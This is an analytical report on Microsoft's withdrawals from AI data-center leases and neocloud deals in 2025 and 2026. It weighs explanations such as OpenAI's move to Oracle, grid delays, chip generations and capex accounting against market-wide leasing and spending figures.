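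Edward Zitron's *Power Cut* drew the gloomiest conclusion, arguing that because data centers take three to six years to complete, Microsoft must have lowered its expectations of future demand. Microsoft was unusually well placed to judge that demand, since it ran OpenAI's computing and sold its own AI products. Zitron thought the cuts contradicted the idea that generative AI would transform the economy. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities thought they looked like "business as usual" for a company of Microsoft's size, and noted that many of the leases had never been signed, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft disinvestment in AI data centers has some in tech industry wondering*.

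Zitron was right that a decision about land is a better guide to the distant future than a year's budget. But his estimate that Microsoft had abandoned the equivalent of 14% of its existing capacity compares working data centers with letters of intent, many of which might never have led to a building. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* understated the cancellations. It compared the cancelled leases with an estimated 20 gigawatts of leased power and concluded that more than 98% of Microsoft's commitments were untouched. But 20 gigawatts is about twice the total capacity that SemiAnalysis later expected Microsoft to have in 2028. A fairer comparison uses SemiAnalysis's count of binding leases for buildings due to open between 2025 and 2028. Microsoft had roughly five gigawatts of these, and the cancelled leases come to about 4% of that.

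TD Cowen's analysts changed their emphasis within three days, in a second note on February 24. They wrote that OpenAI was moving its additional work to Oracle and SoftBank, and that the effect on total demand for leased data centers was "net neutral". They found that demand from Meta, Google and the Oracle and SoftBank partnership had risen over the past year, while Amazon's had held steady. Fewer people noticed this note than the one about cancelled leases, although it contained better evidence about AI spending as a whole.

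### More withdrawals in the spring

In another note on March 26, TD Cowen's analysts wrote that Microsoft had abandoned two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. They attributed this largely to a decision not to support additional training work for OpenAI, but they still thought Microsoft had more capacity than its current forecast required. Their checks also indicated that other tenants were taking over the space, with Google doing so abroad and Meta in the United States, according to *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025). Nvidia's shares still fell by about 5%.

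The two gigawatts probably include much of what TD Cowen had described in February, so adding the totals would count some capacity twice. They came from deals that Microsoft had not yet signed. TD Cowen separately reported that Microsoft had deferred or cancelled some existing leases in the past month, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*, but press reports gave no size for these. Patel and colleagues agreed that the two gigawatts were non-binding letters of intent, but thought Microsoft had dropped considerably more than that. The headlines therefore made the deals sound firmer than they were and understated how many Microsoft had dropped.

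They also thought investors were watching the wrong thing. The abandoned leases would affect capacity only from 2027, but Microsoft had frozen construction of 1.5 gigawatts of data centers on its own land that were due to open in 2025 and 2026. Workers were still preparing the ground at some sites, but Microsoft had stopped putting up the buildings and had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. Checks among landlords can easily miss this kind of freeze, because no landlord loses a tenant when a company stops building for itself.

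On April 3, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) reported that Microsoft had halted talks or delayed sites in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin. A few days later Noelle Walsh, the president of Microsoft's cloud operations, acknowledged that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects". These included a $1 billion project in Ohio, where Microsoft would set aside two of its three sites for farming, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (2025).

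Later in April, analysts at Wells Fargo reported that Amazon had also paused some lease talks, mostly outside the United States. Amazon had stopped the letters of intent and statements of qualifications that come before a lease, but it was not cancelling signed leases. The analysts could not tell how large the pause was or whether it was concerning, and they found Meta, Google and Oracle still active, according to Cyprus Mail's *Amazon has halted some data center leasing talks, analysts say* (2025). Miller called the pause "routine capacity management".

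Microsoft and Amazon had now slowed their leasing within a year of each other, which looked more like a sector-wide pullback than Microsoft's slowdown alone had. But the evidence about Amazon was thin, and Miller's explanation was plausible for a company that had been signing leases quickly.

### Oversupply, OpenAI, new chips or late power

People offered four main explanations for Microsoft's withdrawals, and each has some evidence behind it.

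The case for oversupply rests on how much Microsoft gave up, including land. TD Cowen's analysts suspected that most of the surplus was in places where Microsoft could not easily use it for ordinary cloud services. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, SemiAnalysis also blamed weaker demand for Microsoft's own AI products than the company had expected. A company can be short of computing this year and still expect to have too much in three years. So Microsoft's managers were not necessarily contradicting the cancellations when they kept telling investors that they could not meet demand, although Zitron treated this as a contradiction. The shortage in early 2025 also does not show that TD Cowen had misread Microsoft's forecast, though the forecast itself may have been wrong.

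The evidence about OpenAI is stronger because it comes from several independent facts. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive computing provider until January 21, 2025, when the companies changed their agreement to let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere, though Microsoft kept a right of first refusal. On the same day, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. TD Cowen's earlier checks had indicated that the Wisconsin site, where Microsoft paused the later phases in December 2024, was meant for OpenAI. Oracle's demand for leases also rose as Microsoft's fell.

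It is less clear whether Microsoft gave up OpenAI's business or lost it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described it as a choice in *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 podcast interview, telling Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company". Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, accept that Microsoft had reasons to hold back, since OpenAI would have supplied close to half of Microsoft's cloud revenue within a few years, at lower margins than other customers. But they think that slow building also played a key part. Microsoft's first phase in Wisconsin was still not operating more than two years after work began, whereas Oracle broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and had computers running there by September 2025. Which company made the decision hardly matters for the growth of AI as a whole,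 because OpenAI still wanted the computing and bought it from someone else.

New chips are a plausible reason to pause a half-designed building, but they explain much less well why Microsoft abandoned land and letters of intent. Each generation of Nvidia's chips draws more power per rack and needs different cooling, so a hall designed for one may be poorly suited to the next. Microsoft gave this reason early on, when it said it had paused work in Wisconsin to consider how recent changes in technology might affect its designs. Nadella repeated it in November, saying that Microsoft did not want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation. But new chips do not make undeveloped land obsolete, and Meta and Google, which also had to plan for them, took over the sites.

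Power delays seem the least likely main cause of the cancellations. Landlords did face such delays, and John Annand of Info-Tech Research Group suggested that Microsoft might be leaving landlords who were behind schedule so it could build its own data centers. But Microsoft was slowing its own construction at the same time, and SemiAnalysis found that many of the stalled sites had already secured their energy and approvals. TD Cowen's analysts thought Microsoft was using the delays to justify getting out of leases it no longer wanted. Backfilling also suggests that power wasn't the main cause, since a new tenant would inherit any delay.

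The evidence suggests that OpenAI's move was the main cause and that the oversupply mostly resulted from it. Microsoft had reserved sites for OpenAI growth that it would no longer host, which left it with more sites than it forecast needing. Changes in chip design also gave it a reason to spread construction over more years. Nadella also wanted more of the capacity in other countries, partly because European rules limit where companies can process data.

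This account relies heavily on SemiAnalysis, which sells data-center research, and on Nadella, who had a strong incentive to present the pause as strategy. But Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, joined the November interview and challenged Nadella. Patel estimated that Microsoft would have about 9.5 gigawatts in 2028, down from the 12 to 13 SemiAnalysis had forecast before the pause. Nadella did not dispute the size of the reduction. He said Microsoft wanted to build "slightly differently" in terms of the type of work, location and timing, and might spread the missing 3.5 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028.

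### Microsoft runs short

The first sign that Microsoft had cut too far came on its earnings call at the end of April 2025. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said the company had hoped to have enough AI capacity to meet demand by the end of June, but demand had grown faster than expected and the shortage would last longer. Nadella added that Microsoft was short of power, and Hood said he meant data-center space.

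Microsoft's capital spending fell in the same quarter, by about 5% to $21.4 billion. CIO Dive reported that this was the first quarterly fall since the start of the company's 2023 fiscal year. Hood attributed it to the timing of lease deliveries. That is believable, because most of the sites in the news about cancelled leases would not have entered the accounts for years, so cancelling them probably had little effect on that quarter's spending.

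By November Microsoft was looking for capacity almost anywhere, building and leasing data centers and signing deals to rent chips from neoclouds, including Nebius, Lambda and Iris Energy. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues considered renting from neoclouds the worst of these options, since Microsoft now had to pay other companies' profit margins for computing it could have owned. They blamed the pause partly on "a lack of belief in AI" and argued that Microsoft had underestimated demand for rented computing from companies such as Meta.

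Nadella defended the rentals as a sensible way to serve demand that Microsoft could now see. His argument has some merit, because renting for a few years carries less risk than owning a building for decades. But Microsoft would hardly have frozen sites due to open in 2025 and 2026 if it had foreseen the shortage. As Zitron had argued, the cancellations revealed lower expectations inside a well-informed company, but those expectations turned out to be too low.

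In March 2026 OpenAI decided not to expand at the Stargate campus in Abilene, and some observers again suspected weak demand. Microsoft then leased close to a gigawatt on an adjacent campus, according to Structure Research. That autumn Microsoft withdrew from a new set of deals, for partly different reasons.

### Whether other tenants made up the difference

The reports of backfilling also came from channel checks, and landlords have an interest in saying that a departing tenant is easy to replace. Even if Meta did take a site that Microsoft had left, it may have done so instead of leasing a different one, in which case total demand still fell. Only figures for the whole market can show whether demand fell.

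Hyperscalers leased 7.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States in the third quarter of 2025, more than the seven gigawatts they leased in all of 2024, according to TD Cowen figures reported in CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth*. That brought the year's total to 11.3 gigawatts, and tenants were negotiating for another 10.2. Hyperscalers had therefore leased 3.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2025, slightly more than half the 2024 total, so leasing kept up with the previous year's average pace even while the cancellations were causing alarm.

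Oracle accounted for most of the record, leasing 5.4 of the 7.4 gigawatts, mostly to serve OpenAI. Google took about 0.6, Amazon 0.3 and Meta 0.2. Without Oracle, the quarter's total would have been two gigawatts, a little above the 2024 average of 1.75. Other companies' demand had therefore held up, but the increase came largely from OpenAI, whose growth Microsoft had declined to support. Lenders and landlords who had relied on Microsoft's finances now relied more on Oracle's, and on OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle.

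Empty space also remained scarce. Mintz's *Data Centers Close 2025 With Record Demand, Rising Rents* (2026) reports that JLL measured North American vacancy at 1% at the end of 2025. CBRE's *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* (2026) put it at 1.4% and found that tenants in the eight main markets had taken up 38% more new space than in 2024. These figures rule out a glut in 2025, but they are a poor guide to later demand because many of the tenants who moved in that year had signed their leases long before. TD Cowen's count of new leases is better evidence that the sector had not pulled back.

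### Earlier pauses at Google and Meta

Google stopped leasing and started again before Microsoft did. The Wells Fargo analysts recalled that Google had slowed its leasing in 2024 and walked away from close to two gigawatts of signed leases, roughly ten times the amount in TD Cowen's February note about Microsoft. Google then leased much faster in 2025. In the analysts' experience, a hyperscaler that has signed many leases often takes six to 12 months to absorb the capacity before leasing more. Microsoft's pause lasted longer, from mid-2024 until well into 2025. Both companies stopped and restarted during a boom, so their history is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI revenue were falling.

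TD Cowen's analysts compared Microsoft with Meta. In 2022, Meta cancelled a $4 billion spending programme for the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds. It then got out of several American data-center leases, blaming delays in power and facilities, as Microsoft later did. The analysts thought Microsoft was using the same tactic, which suggested it might be preparing to spend less.

Meta's capital spending did fall after its cancellations, from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. But it rose to $39 billion in 2024, and Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025. By then Meta was also moving into the American sites that Microsoft had given up.

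## Why Microsoft and others withdrew from data-center deals in 2026

In late 2025 Microsoft was renting AI chips from almost any company that could supply them, but a year later it began giving up some of that capacity. Between October 18 and November 8, 2026, news outlets reported four withdrawals, and investors again wondered whether one of the best-informed buyers of computing had lowered its expectations. Microsoft's reasons varied from deal to deal, and one of the sites had no prospect of electricity before the 2030s.

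### What Microsoft gave up

The Telegraph reported on October 18 that Microsoft had ended its agreement for a data center that the neocloud Nscale planned at Loughton, north-east of London. Reuters relayed the story the same day (KSL, *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports*), and Microsoft confirmed it a day later. In early November the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had declined to expand at Nscale's campus in Texas. A person familiar with the matter confirmed this to Reuters, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026).

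Bloomberg reported on November 6 that Microsoft was giving up AI servers it rented from Oracle, according to Reuters' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use* (2026) notes that The Information separately reported that Microsoft had not renewed the contract, but neither company had publicly confirmed it.

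The evidence that Microsoft withdrew from a deal in West Virginia is weaker. *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026) reported that Microsoft had dropped a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts there, but named no source. Three days earlier, *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (格隆汇, 2026), a Chinese market-news item, reported that Microsoft had left three Nscale projects. West Virginia could be the third, after Loughton and Texas, but the item did not name the projects.

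| Deal | Size | Microsoft's commitment | Reported reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle servers for Bing | Undisclosed | A rental contract that it did not renew | Older chips | Bloomberg, The Information |
| Expansion of Nscale's Texas campus | 700 megawatts | An option that it did not use | None specific to the site | Financial Times, Reuters |
| West Virginia | 1,350 megawatts | A letter of intent | None specific to the site | Securities Times only |
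| Nscale's Loughton site | About 50 megawatts | An agreement to rent computing, which it ended | No grid power until the 2030s | The Telegraph, Reuters, AFP |

The size of Loughton is an estimate. Nscale planned to install 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026), and about 104,000 in the first 240 megawatts of its Texas campus.

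The three sites total about 2.1 gigawatts, compared with the 7.4 gigawatts that hyperscalers leased in the United States in the third quarter of 2025. An option and a letter of intent covered nearly all of the 2.1 gigawatts, so Microsoft had never promised to pay for most of it. Only the Oracle servers were already running.

Reuters' source said Microsoft's existing Texas agreement with Nscale, which covers the first 240 megawatts, would continue. Some coverage made the Texas decision sound like a departure. Blanco (2026), in *Microsoft recorta neoclouds*, a summary of CNBC's reporting, wrote that Microsoft had not renewed its contract with Nscale there.

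### Oracle's old chips

Oracle announced in November 2023 that Microsoft would run the AI model behind Bing's conversational search on Oracle's servers. People in the industry took the deal as an early sign of a severe shortage, because Microsoft was renting from a rival. Bloomberg's sources said the servers contained an older generation of Nvidia chips and no longer fit Microsoft's specifications.

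If chips become useless after three years, cloud companies that spread their cost over six years are overstating their profits, and lenders that accept chips as security are taking more risk than they think. Oracle replied that demand remained strong, including for earlier generations of chips. Deccan Chronicle reports that Oracle had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price.

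Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft decided that the chips no longer suited one of its own services, while Oracle's figure reflects what other customers will pay. Newer chips answer more queries for the same electricity, so a company with plenty of them for a particular job may turn down old ones that a smaller customer would want.

Oracle's figure is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only the customers who renewed. If half of them renewed at 20% more and Oracle rented the other half's chips to new customers at 40% less than the original price, the average price would fall by 10%, even though every renewal was at a premium.

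The premium also partly reflects the shortage. Four-year-old contracts were signed around 2022, before most of the AI boom, when customers had less reason to compete for chips. Customers that renew during a shortage pay more because they have few alternatives, and that premium could vanish once supply catches up. Old chips would also lose value if electricity became much scarcer than new chips, since an owner with a fixed power supply could earn more by replacing them. So although the renewals are good evidence that some customers still wanted old chips in 2026, they are weak evidence of what those chips will earn in 2028.

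The Oracle withdrawal is probably weak evidence about demand for AI in general. In June 2026 a $3 billion deal between Microsoft and Oracle fell through because Oracle did not meet the US government's security requirements for cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026). Oracle called that account inaccurate. If the ServerNews account is right, Microsoft was still interested in more of Oracle's computing capacity while it was letting the Bing contract lapse.

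### A building without electricity

Microsoft's withdrawal from Nscale's planned data center in Loughton, Essex, has the best-documented cause. Nscale had aimed to open the site in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), but grid officials reportedly told it not to expect power until the 2030s. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, told CNBC that the decision had to do with Nscale's access to electricity. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue".

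Both companies had reasons to prefer this explanation, particularly Nscale, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a connection date in the 2030s would have been reason enough for Microsoft to leave even if it badly needed computing power, because the building could not run its chips until then. The withdrawal is therefore very weak evidence about demand.

Microsoft said its decision concerned "a single site". Securities Times valued the Loughton deal at about $3 billion, while Nscale's share prospectus put its agreements with Microsoft at up to $43.8 billion by the end of 2033. The loss matters more to the site. According to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*, Microsoft would have been the anchor tenant, the main customer whose rent makes a project worth financing, and Nscale had announced no other.

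OpenAI had already withdrawn in 2026 from a partnership with Nscale and Nvidia to build a British version of Stargate, and it blamed high energy costs, BNN Bloomberg reports. A company can wait for a grid connection, but if electricity will still be expensive once it is connected, it has good reason to build in another country.

### Late and expensive neoclouds

Microsoft's commitments to rent computing from neoclouds grew from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, according to ServerNews. Some of its managers were unhappy with the cost and with delays in getting the capacity. Securities Times reported that around the time Microsoft decided against renewing with Oracle, it began to supervise some partners' construction more closely, left projects it considered risky and debated whether to sign more neocloud contracts.

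In early November, Microsoft had not decided which neoclouds to drop. CNBC's sources said it was reviewing its partners, including CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda and Nscale, and wanted to prioritize its own data centers. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company's strategy was about flexibility and choice. In another statement, the company called such changes a normal and responsible way to manage large projects.

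There is good evidence that the delays were real. When Microsoft lowered its spending guidance in October, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed late neocloud deliveries and said some chip contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027. Business Insider then used satellite images to examine the construction sites, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). IREN, which is building for Microsoft in Texas, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI revenue into 2027, EconoTimes reports. Because IREN had reason to hide a delay from its shareholders, its admission is stronger evidence for Hood's account than Microsoft's own statements.

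Late delivery is expensive for a neocloud. At the end of August 2026, Nscale had $103.4 billion of long-term contracts, but only $2.6 billion of that, or 2.5%, was for active service. The contracts are take-or-pay, so a customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. But Microsoft's payments depend on Nscale delivering the computing and keeping it available. Until Nscale does so, the value of the contracts depends on its ability to build on time.

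Microsoft's decision to turn down the extra 700 megawatts in Texas is the withdrawal hardest to reconcile with a shortage, and nobody has publicly explained it. Nscale planned to start that phase in late 2027, and the Financial Times estimated that it might have been worth tens of billions of dollars to the company. If the option fixed the price in 2025 and rents had risen since, it should have been attractive, because Microsoft could have used the computing itself or rented it to its cloud customers. But the price is not public, and the option may have let Nscale charge the market rate.

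Microsoft may have expected to build the same capacity more cheaply itself, which would fit the reports about its review. It may also have become less confident about demand in 2028. It was certainly short of computing capacity in 2026. *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the company had asked Amazon for help with GitHub, its service for programmers, because AI use was growing so fast. But Microsoft was also short of capacity while it was giving up sites in early 2025, so the 2026 shortage does not rule out caution about 2028.

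Cost and delay are the most likely reasons for the Texas decision, since people familiar with Microsoft's thinking cited both as complaints about neoclouds in general. The only reported explanation for the West Virginia decision is that Microsoft was leaving risky projects. A real loss of confidence is hardest to rule out in these two deals, but they were also the least binding.

### Grid queues and hostile voters

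Loughton's problem is common. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, projected in November 2026 that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The increase is equivalent to roughly 59 gigawatts of constant demand, about 28 times the capacity of the three sites Microsoft gave up.

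The IEA found that late grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging were limiting growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them. Some of the excess projects are backups, but connection delays also affect the sites companies actually want.

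A developer can try to avoid the queue by generating its own electricity, and Nscale is looking for alternative power sources at Loughton. But many others want to do the same. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, had a $197 billion order book in the autumn of 2026 as sales to AI data centers grew.

Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium in October, DCD reported,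 and the governor-elect of Texas has pledged to halt approvals until a legislative session addresses residents' interests.

Securities Times linked Microsoft's review to this political backlash, but the dates do not fit well. Microsoft turned down the Texas option months before Nscale filed its prospectus in September, had left Loughton by mid-October, and had been switching off Oracle's servers for months. The election cannot have caused those decisions, although Microsoft may have anticipated the opposition.

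Because construction takes so long, a town that votes down a project in November 2026 mainly reduces the computing available from 2028 onward, and the developer may find another town. A statewide halt would be much harder to get around, especially in Texas, where companies have planned some of the largest sites.

### Too little demand or too little power

The computing that companies add in a year is limited both by what buyers order and by what builders can supply with power and equipment. Suppose buyers want 100 units of new computing in 2028, but grids, permits and factories allow only 70. If buyers cut their orders to 85, builders still deliver 70, because weaker demand reduces the total only once orders fall below the supply limit. But if a new delay lowers that limit to 60, builders deliver only 60, even if demand stayed the same.

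Losing computing capacity slows AI laboratories equally whatever the cause, but the cause affects how growth recovers. Growth can recover quickly if customers are only waiting for power, because they will fill new data centers as soon as they open, but adding power will not restore demand if customers have lost interest.

Rents help distinguish a building bottleneck from falling demand. When building is the bottleneck, tenants leave sites without power but compete for those that have it, which raises rents. When demand falls, tenants also leave sites that have power, and landlords have to cut rents to replace them. Oracle's renewals at higher prices suggest a bottleneck, subject to the reservations above.

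A grid delay can also cause a financing problem. If the anchor tenant leaves because of the delay, the developer struggles to borrow for a building that has no customer. The project may then stop for lack of money, even if the grid operator later finds a way to connect it.

On this reasoning, Microsoft's departure from Loughton barely reduces the computing available in 2027 and 2028, because the site would have had no grid power in those years. The Texas expansion could make a difference, but only if nobody else rents it. Nscale planned to start it in late 2027, and its 700 megawatts equal about 7% of the 9.5 gigawatts that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to have in 2028.

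### Who could take the capacity

In 2025 Google, Meta and Oracle took over much of the demand or space that Microsoft gave up. In 2026 the most obvious candidates to do so are the AI laboratories. Anthropic is already one of Nscale's two largest customers and has started signing its own leases. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said after the midterm elections that the company would continue with its American data centers. Both laboratories are growing fast, but lenders have less reason to trust them than to trust Google or Meta.

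Oracle is less likely to step in again. It recently dropped a plan to lease up to 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Tencent, a deal worth $7 billion over five years, after concerns in the United States, so it may have its own capacity to fill.

A new tenant would also take over different assets now than in 2025. Microsoft mostly gave up land and buildings that year, where another hyperscaler could install its own choice of chips. Oracle rents out computing with the chips already installed, so its next customer has to want those older chips.

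By early November 2026, nobody had publicly taken over any of the four deals. Oracle's spokesperson did not name a new user for the Bing servers. The Loughton site cannot serve anyone until it has electricity. Nscale was discussing the Texas capacity with several major customers, according to Reuters' source, though it had already had months to find a customer.

Texas is the best place to check whether another company takes over the abandoned capacity. If one signs for the 700 megawatts in time for a late-2027 start, the computing will only have moved from one company to another. If none does, weak demand becomes a more plausible explanation for the withdrawal, unless Texas has by then stopped approving new sites.

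## What capital-spending guidance measures and how it has been revised

Microsoft lowered its forecast of 2026 capital spending twice, from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. Three quarters of the total reduction came from a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases, which did not remove any chips from its plans. Someone who didn't know this and saw the lower forecasts alongside the news about Nscale and Oracle could reasonably conclude that the company was losing confidence in AI.

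### How companies set and give guidance

American companies do not have to publish numerical forecasts of their capital spending, known as capex guidance. When a company does give one, the chief financial officer usually presents it on a conference call with analysts after each quarter's results. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the results release for July to September 2026, contains no forecast and refers investors to the call. On its calls, Microsoft says it accepts no duty to update its forward-looking statements.

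Managers estimate the current year's capital spending largely by adding up the chips due to arrive, the buildings due for completion and the leases due to begin. By autumn they have committed to nearly all of these, so a revision in October is more likely to come from prices or late deliveries than from a change of mind about AI. Managers who had changed their minds could adjust the following year's budget much more.

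Even a forecast for the next three months can be well off. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in July to September 2025 after predicting $30 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company. A year later it spent $45.2 billion after predicting more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft missed by about $5 billion each time, first over and then under, so a miss of that size is not unusual for the company.

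### What each company counts

The four largest spenders do not define capex in the same way.

| Company | What its forecast counts |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Cash paid for property and equipment |
| Alphabet | Cash paid for property and equipment |
| Meta | Cash paid, plus the principal it repays on finance leases |
| Microsoft | Equipment and buildings received, plus the full value of each finance lease when it begins |

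Suppose Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lease identical buildings, each under a ten-year finance lease worth $1 billion with the principal repaid evenly. Microsoft adds $1 billion to its capex on the first day. Meta adds $100 million a year because its definition of capex includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet add nothing to the figure they forecast.

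Microsoft's figures for these measures can differ by billions of dollars in a single quarter. In January to March 2026, it reported $31.9 billion of capex, including $4.7 billion of finance leases. The other $27.2 billion was for assets it bought, but it paid $30.9 billion in cash because some of the bills were for earlier deliveries. In the next quarter, its cash payments and purchases differed by less than half a billion dollars.

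Microsoft's spending growth can also be misread because its fiscal year runs from July to June. The company spent more than $145 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*, and expects to spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026. Its quarterly figures add up to about $118 billion for calendar 2025. The calendar 2026 forecast therefore implies growth of about 44% over calendar 2025, but comparing it with fiscal 2026 would make the growth look like 17%.

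All of these figures leave out some computing capacity. Microsoft's annual report lists $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not begun by June 30, 2026, nearly twice its capex forecast for the year. Meta also has a second project like Hyperion, in Texas, which it will rent starting in 2028. It owns 20% of the two projects, which are expected to cost $41 billion together, according to Fitzgerald. Other investors therefore put up about $33 billion for buildings that Meta will use. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's share would appear in its capex.

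Mixing definitions of capital spending can produce an apparent slowdown. Fitzgerald, who includes Amazon's finance leases, counts over $515 billion of spending by the four companies in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the other three companies' spending leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for the year would then seem to leave only $41 billion for the fourth quarter, about half of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third. Amazon has announced no such cut. Part of the apparent drop comes from comparing a total that includes finance leases with a forecast that excludes them. Amazon may also be on course to exceed its forecast, as it did in 2025.

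### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The first table gives the companies' capital-spending forecasts for 2025, in billions of dollars, from their quarterly announcements. Microsoft's row covers its fiscal year, which ended in June 2025.

| Company | January–February | April–May | July | October | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 100 | Unchanged | About 118 | About 125 | About 130 |
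| Alphabet | 75 | Unchanged | 85 | 91–93 | 91.4 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 64–72 | 66–72 | 70–72 | 72.2 |
| Microsoft | 80 | Unchanged | Year over | Year over | 88 |

Amazon's July figure is inferred from its statement that it would keep spending at about its second-quarter rate. Microsoft's $80 billion was for AI data centers alone, while the $88 billion is its total capital spending, so the difference does not mean Microsoft spent more than planned.

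The other three companies each spent more than they first forecast, by about 30% at Amazon, 22% at Alphabet and 16% at Meta (measured from the middle of its range). All their revisions in 2025 were upward, although the year began with DeepSeek and the reports of cancelled leases. By October their forecasts were within about 4% of what they spent, as expected once most of the year's deliveries had arrived.

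The figures for 2026 come from Fitzgerald, except those for April, which come from Gerut's *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (2026).

| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | – | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | None given | 190 | 175 | 170 |
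| Total | 640 or more | – | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The January total includes Fitzgerald's own estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion between January and July.

Between July and October, Meta's increase and Microsoft's reduction offset each other at the bottom of the combined range and lowered the top by only $5 billion. If Microsoft had kept its old lease accounting, the July total would have been $735 billion to $760 billion, so the accounting change affected the total more than all the revisions since.

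Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital-spending forecasts for 2026 by about 11%, or about $55 billion, between January and October of that year. Over the same months of 2025, they raised their forecasts for that year by 21%, or about $50 billion. Weaker demand could explain the smaller percentage increase in 2026, but a shortage of power and parts could explain it equally well. Some of the 2026 increase only covered higher prices.

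### Why dollars mislead about computing

On Microsoft's call of April 29, 2026, Amy Hood estimated that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion capital-spending forecast. The forecast is 61% above the $118 billion spent in 2025. Without the price increases, it would be about $165 billion, or 40% above 2025. If Hood measured the increases from 2025 price levels, then the amount Microsoft planned to buy grew by 40%, and higher prices made up about a third of the planned growth in spending.

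Higher component prices accounted for an even larger share of the increase in the following quarter. Microsoft's capex rose by $9.1 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. Hood had told analysts to expect component prices to add about $5 billion, and new finance leases were $0.9 billion higher. That leaves roughly $3 billion for more equipment and buildings. Microsoft said it added about a gigawatt of capacity in each quarter, although data centers that open in one quarter are built with money spent over several earlier quarters.

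Meta also blamed component prices for part of its increase in April, and Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Gerut that companies were willing to pay more for memory chips. High prices are a sign of strong demand, because buyers are competing for a limited supply, but they don't add computing capacity. If memory became cheap again, Microsoft could lower its forecast by as much as $25 billion and still buy everything it had planned.

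Spending in dollars can also understate the growth of computing capacity. Satya Nadella said in July that Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware it uses. The mix of purchases also matters. According to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, about 75% of Microsoft's capex in July to September 2026 went to short-lived assets, chiefly processors, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier. Spending on these assets therefore roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, before allowing for higher prices, while total capex rose by 30%.

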